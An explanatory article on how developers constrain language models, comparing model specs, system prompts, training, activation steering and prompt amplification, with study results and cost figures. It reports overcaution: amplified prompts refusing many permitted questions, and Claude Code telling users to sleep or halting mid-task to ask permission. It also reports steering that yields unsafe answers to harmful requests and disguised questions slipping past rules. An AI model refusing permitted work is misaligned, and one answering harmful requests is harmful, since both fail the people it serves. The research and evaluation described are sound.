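The model avoids abuse by default, but a user who asks for a roast should get one. OpenAI keeps its hard rules few because they apply to everyone who builds on its models. Most are prohibitions covering catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to undermine the ranking of instructions.

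Hard rules and defaults both come from training. A model needs some tone even when nobody has specified one, so defaults are trained, and instructions then change them. Hard rules have to be trained because API customers write their own prompts. OpenAI also relies on monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, such as honesty and minimizing harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style but keeps an updated ranking of instructions. Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code's prompt. But the change to the Model Spec may be smaller than it sounds.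 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases.

*OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, likens the revision to Anthropic's use of a written constitution to guide its models. The January 2026 version of that constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

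OpenAI argues that models need detailed rules even as they get better at judging what people want, because intelligence doesn't settle which values should win when they conflict. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse, and the public would have no written boundary to argue about. But OpenAI accepts that some rules only make up for a model's weaknesses. For example, the Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering problems that require calculation, which models now learn to do through RL.

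This suggests that developers can delete rules that compensate for poor judgment, like the one on comments, once a model's judgment is good enough. But any rule that reflects a choice between values, such as how much personal information a model may reveal, still has to be written down somewhere, however capable the model is.

Writing a rule down doesn't train the model to follow it, however. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, so training lags behind it. Training can also teach an unwanted habit, as it did with ChatGPT's goblins, and it can't cover every situation users create. A model may also learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. 凤凰网科技 reported that, after the October revision, OpenAI said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that it was exploring new training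 methods. In the meantime, a company can use the system prompt to correct some of the differences.

### Steering the internal signals

Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal signals while it runs, takes up no space in the prompt, and the company can switch it off immediately. It therefore seems to combine the advantages of training and instructing, but the simpler versions badly damage the model's answers.

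*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that finds internal features linked to a requested behavior and adjusts them. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions in 14 requested styles, such as humorous, concise or empathetic. A judge model rated how coherent the written reasoning was and how well it matched the requested style.

| Model and method | MMLU accuracy (%) | Coherence (out of 5) | Match to requested style (out of 5) |
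|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no style requested | 64.1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Style in the prompt | 66.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Steering | 46.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no style requested | 85.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Style in the prompt | 86.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Steering | 73.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Accuracy was lower with steering than with prompting, falling from 66% to 46% in the smaller model and from 87% to 73% in the larger one. Compared with no requested style, the right baseline for measuring capability loss, steering lowered accuracy by 18 and 12 points. The loss varied greatly by style, and the smaller model scored 61% when steered to be concise but 32% when steered to be humorous. Some of the loss may come from answers that counted as wrong because they lacked the required tag, although those answers tended to be incoherent anyway.

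Prompting appears to leave capabilities intact in this test partly because it had so little effect on style. In the larger model, it hardly changed the style rating. Many answers to academic questions were already professional and analytical, so prompting for those styles had little to change. To compare the two methods fairly, Sprejer and colleagues needed to adjust them until they changed the style equally.

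Steering can damage written answers as well as multiple-choice scores. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9. It scored only 51.4 against 89.1 for imitating public figures, probably because the model needs facts about someone like Marie Curie to sound like her. Steered answers also averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. These averages cover a wide range of steering strengths, the strongest of which made answers useless, so a well-chosen setting might do better.

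Newer methods try to copy what a prompt does inside the model. Ordinary steering adds the same vector z to the model's internal state A at every token:

A′ = A + α × z

Here α sets the strength. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt works differently. It changes the internal state strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others. They therefore trained a small function λ that reads the current state and decides how strongly to steer at each token:

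A′ = A + α × λ(A) × z

To train it, they collected answers in which a prompt had produced the behavior, then taught the steered model to reach the same internal states without the prompt. This method is similar to context distillation, except that the original weights stay fixed.

They tested the method on three undesirable traits, including sycophancy. At the same level of coherence, their best version outscored prompting slightly in two Llama models and clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, with 83.9 out of 100 against 71.6. An ordinary steering method scored between 29 and 35 in the same three models. The varying strength explains only part of this improvement, because a constant vector trained in every layer to imitate the prompt did nearly as well, and in one model did better.

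The results were weaker for format rules. Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of them when prompted and at most 71.9% when steered. Combining the prompt with steering in a single layer raised compliance to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. In Mistral 7B, the same combination raised compliance from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. Heyman and Vandeputte measured coherence rather than accuracy on an unrelated task, so it is still unknown whether imitating a prompt avoids the losses on MMLU. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters.

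Steering can also affect safety in ways that testing the equivalent prompt doesn't reveal. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 25 personalities, using either prompts or steering, and sent them harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, a highly conscientious and agreeable personality was among the safest when prompted, but steering the model toward it led to unsafe answers 81.8% of the time, the highest rate of all. This is probably because the model's internal direction for conscientiousness points away from its direction for refusal.

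Other models showed the opposite pattern. In Gemma 3 27B, prompting led to unsafe answers 31.6% of the time across all the personalities, while steering did so only 10.8% of the time. A company that switches from a prompt to steering therefore has to repeat its safety tests, even if the intended personality stays the same.

### Turning up the system prompt

A system prompt may be clear and still lose out to a model's trained habits. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, strengthen it by running the model twice at each step, once with the real system prompt s and once with a default one d, such as "You are a helpful assistant." They then exaggerate the difference. For each possible token t, the new probability is proportional to

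p(t | s) × [p(t | s) / p(t | d)]^α

When α is 0, this is ordinary prompting. Suppose a medical assistant has to refuse questions about other subjects, and a user asks about quantum mechanics. The model's first word is "Sorry" 5% of the time with the default prompt and 30% of the time with the real one. Otherwise, it starts to answer the question. An α of 1 raises the probability of "Sorry" to 78%, and an α of 2 raises it to 97%.

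The method also exaggerates differences that the developer doesn't want. If the real prompt makes the model slightly too cautious about a genuine medical question, so that "Sorry" rises from 1% to 4%, an α of 2 turns that 4% into 41%. Something like this seems to have happened to Llama 3.1 8B when Dong and colleagues restricted it to particular subjects:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Permitted questions accepted (%) | Other questions refused (%) | Disguised other questions refused (%) |
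|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
| Amplified, α = 2 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Amplified against an "overly helpful" prompt, α = 3 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 |

In the last row, they replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything, which was the behavior they wanted to suppress. The model then refused far more of the questions it should refuse and still accepted nearly all the others. But it hardly improved on questions disguised to get past the rule, so this version is more useful for everyday mistakes than for attacks.

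For rules about format and length, an α of 1 raised compliance in all five models tested, by 8.5 points in Llama and by 1 to 2.5 in the others. At an α of 2, four of the five followed fewer rules than with the ordinary prompt. Amplification also reduced ability in mathematics, even though Dong and colleagues told the models to answer problems as a highly proficient student would. At an α of 1, Llama lost 8 points and the other models changed by 2.5 points or less. At 2, all five lost between 7.5 and 18 points.

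Amplification also roughly doubles the computation for each answer, which is expensive for a service with millions of users. It needs the model's scores for every possible token, so a company could offer it for its own model, but customers generally couldn't add it through an API. All the models in the study were open-weight, with 32 billion parameters or fewer. For now, amplification makes most sense for a developer who runs a model like these, has one rule the model keeps breaking, and can test moderate settings on both permitted and forbidden requests.

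### What the choice depends on

For most rules, the practical choice is still between a prompt and training, and it depends most on the stakes. A rule against helping with weapons has to hold even when a user is trying hard to get around it, so it needs training, with separate checks in case the training fails. If a model occasionally uses bullet points where it shouldn't, the harm is small and an instruction is enough.

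For the same reason, it matters who could remove the rule. If customers control the prompt, the company has to rely on trained rules. If the company releases the weights, even trained rules offer little protection.

Instruction has a strong advantage when customers need different rules. One company may want a tutor that never gives away the answer, while another wants a homework checker that always does. The same model can serve both if each company writes its own prompt. A separate LoRA adapter for each customer could also work, but each would need its own training and testing.

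A rule that matters in nearly every conversation is a better candidate for training than one that matters in 1% of them. Rare rules could go in something like Claude Code's skills, which the model reads only when they are relevant. If a rule applies often but is right only 90% of the time, it would be better to rewrite it before training it into the weights.

Mistakes are much quicker to correct in a prompt than in a trained model, which is a good reason to start with an instruction even when a company intends to train the behavior later. The company can watch how the rule fails with real users, improve the wording and then distill the result into the model. Training too early risks passing a mistake on to later models.

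An instruction is also easier to test, because a developer can delete it and run the same tasks again. Testing a trained rule the same way requires a second model trained without the rule. However, an instruction can interact with anything else a customer puts in the prompt, and no company can test every combination. Developers can't foresee every prompt a trained rule will apply to either, but the rule doesn't depend on how each customer words it.

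Another reason for training, unrelated to control, is that some rules require a skill, which an instruction doesn't necessarily supply. For example, safety prompts hardly improved models' ability to recognize harmful requests. In such cases, even a better prompt may not work.

These considerations often conflict within a single rule, and then it helps to split the rule. Suppose a chatbot should recognize when a user is in danger and give the number of a local helpline. Recognizing danger takes judgment, has high stakes and applies in every country, so the company should train the model to do it. The phone numbers differ between countries and can change at any time, so they belong in the prompt or in a list the model can look up.

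### What a long prompt costs in money

A company might also move rules into the weights to save money. Suppose a service handles a million requests, each with a 3,000-token system prompt, for a total of 3 billion system-prompt tokens. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, a page that tracks OpenAI's prices, listed GPT-5.5 in August 2026 at $5.00 per million input tokens, or $0.50 per million if the tokens were cached.

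| 3,000-token prompt, a million requests | Cost |
|---|---|
| No caching | $15,000 |
| Nine in ten requests use the stored prompt | $2,850 |
| Every request uses the stored prompt | $1,500 |

Answers averaging 500 tokens would cost $15,000 at the same model's output price of $30 per million tokens. With good caching, the prompt costs a tenth as much as the answers.

If training could replace the whole prompt for $30,000, including data and testing, it would pay for itself after 2 million requests without caching, or 20 million with caching. A very large service would reach 20 million quickly. A small one might have to change the rule before then and pay for training again. A programming assistant can make dozens of requests for one task, because the model reads the prompt again after each tool call.

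Saving money is thus a weak reason on its own for most developers to train a rule. Models follow fewer of the rules in a prompt as the list grows, which is a stronger reason to shorten the prompt.

### How to test a constraint fairly

A company that wants to know what a rule costs can test it before release:

1. Collect several hundred tasks like the ones users bring, along with tests of unrelated abilities, and include open-ended answers as well as multiple-choice questions.
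2. Run the model on all of them with the full prompt. Then remove one line at a time and run them again.
3. Replace the line with harmless text of the same length, to find out how much of any difference comes simply from changing the prompt.
4. For a trained version, train a neutral control on the same requests, with the same settings and the same number of examples, but with answers that ignore the rule.
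5. Adjust the prompted and trained versions until they follow the rule about equally often, and only then compare their scores.
6. Measure how each version handles users who push against the rule, and harmless requests that look as if they break it.

Each version should attempt the same tasks, because this makes a small loss much easier to detect. Suppose the original model solves 80% of the tasks, and the changed model newly fails 5% of all tasks and newly solves 3%, a net loss of 2 points. If the company compares the results task by task, it needs about 800 tasks for this loss to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If it tests the two versions on different sets of tasks, it needs about 3,200 in each set.

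Removing one line at a time can miss how lines interact. If two lines do the same job, deleting either one changes nothing, and the company may wrongly conclude that it can delete both. Two lines can also cause harm only in combination. The company should therefore also test the prompt with groups of related lines removed, and finally with all the lines removed. With 40 lines and the usual 5% threshold, about two lines will seem to matter by chance alone, so the company should retest any line that appears harmful, using new tasks.

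General benchmarks miss some of what bothers users. Wu told Willison that people dislike it when Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, or stops after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. The team turns complaints like these into new tests in order of importance, starting with whether the model completes the task correctly, because that is what users want most directly.

OpenAI recommends starting GPT-5.5 with the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires, then adjusting it against representative examples. Anthropic similarly recommends trying a minimal prompt on the best available model and adding instructions only for the failures that appear. A developer who works this way has a reason for every line and a task for testing whether it is still needed. When a new model arrives, the developer can run those tasks without the old instructions before deciding which of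 them to keep.
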